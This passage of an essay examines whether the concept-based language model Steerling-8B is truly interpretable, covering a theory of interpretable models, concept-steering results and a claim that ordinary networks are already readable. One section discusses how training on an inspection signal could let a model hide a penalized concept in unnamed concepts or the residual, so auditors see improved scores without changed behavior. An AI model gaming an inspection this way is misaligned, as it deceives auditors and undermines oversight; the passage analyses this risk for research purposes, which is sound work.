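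Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, are more optimistic. They set three requirements for an interpretable model:

- **Aligned concepts.** A change that makes a concept more present for a person must also raise the model's score for it. Enlarging an apple in a picture, for instance, must raise "size".
- **Dependence on concepts.** If the concepts stay fixed, the output must stay fixed too.
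- **Manageable rules.** The model may combine concepts only in ways that a person can follow.

They report that language models built from this theory match equivalent opaque ones, and they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artifact of model design. Their theory also covers models with a residual, and they consider how to shield the interpretable part from it. The match shows that a loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show how any loss changes with scale. It also isn't a fully independent check on Guide Labs, since Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for feedback on their report.

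Steerling-8B's named concepts do not meet Barbiero and colleagues' standard for dependence, because the unnamed concepts and the residual can change the output while every named concept's score stays the same.

### Whether matching the labels makes the readings true

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that rewarding a model for matching concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post compares this to training a model on the same signal used to inspect it, which may teach the model only to pass the inspection.

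The architecture rules out the extreme version of this objection. Each concept's contribution is a term in the sum that produces the score, so removing it while holding everything else fixed changes the score by exactly that amount. But the contribution can be tiny, and the concept can encode more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, which would make its label incomplete even though its contribution is numerically correct.

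Suppressing a concept can also affect unrelated words. When they subtracted the direction for "academic and commercial publishing", the scores of publishing words fell, as intended, but those of words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. They removed these increases by keeping only the reductions, but the direction itself still has effects that its name doesn't imply.

Steering gives more direct evidence. Madsen and colleagues added the directions of 72 random concepts to the model's activations and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2.

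| Model and method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| After main training, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Finished base model, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering clearly changed the text, but after the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly Madsen and colleagues steered toward them. The researchers then trained the model to respond to steering and to produce each concept's characteristic words, which makes later tests of steering less independent. Still, in a shorter comparison, the model scored 1.21 for concept presence without this extra training and 1.24 with it, so most of the response didn't depend on the extra training.

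These results show that the concepts can affect the output, but not how much the model normally relies on them. Steering results in finished models have the same limitation.

Steerling-8B's concept loss compares scores with labels of the text, so it does not reward the model for hiding a concept. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training could reward a model for which concepts it uses, which would make training on the inspection signal more worrying. A model penalized for using a named concept could move the same information into the unnamed concepts or the residual. An auditor would then see the named scores improve even though the model's behavior had not changed.

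### Whether ordinary networks are already readable

A concept layer would be less valuable if people could read ordinary networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that they mostly can. He proposes that a neuron grows from one meaning into related ones, whereas many researchers have assumed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they run out of space. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

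In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main function, 7% had two related functions and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. For the image classifier InceptionV1, ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data.

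If these figures are right, they weaken the case for using 8 times the training compute to get readable features. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. The comparison with 2023 also doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of better tools.

Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, and even knowing the main function of each doesn't show which ones produced a particular answer. Steerling-8B gives an auditor a short list of contributions to each token and a vocabulary that stays the same if Guide Labs retrains the model. But many items on that list have no names, and the list doesn't show how the earlier layers computed the concept scores. To find that out, an auditor would need to study Steerling-8B's neurons too.
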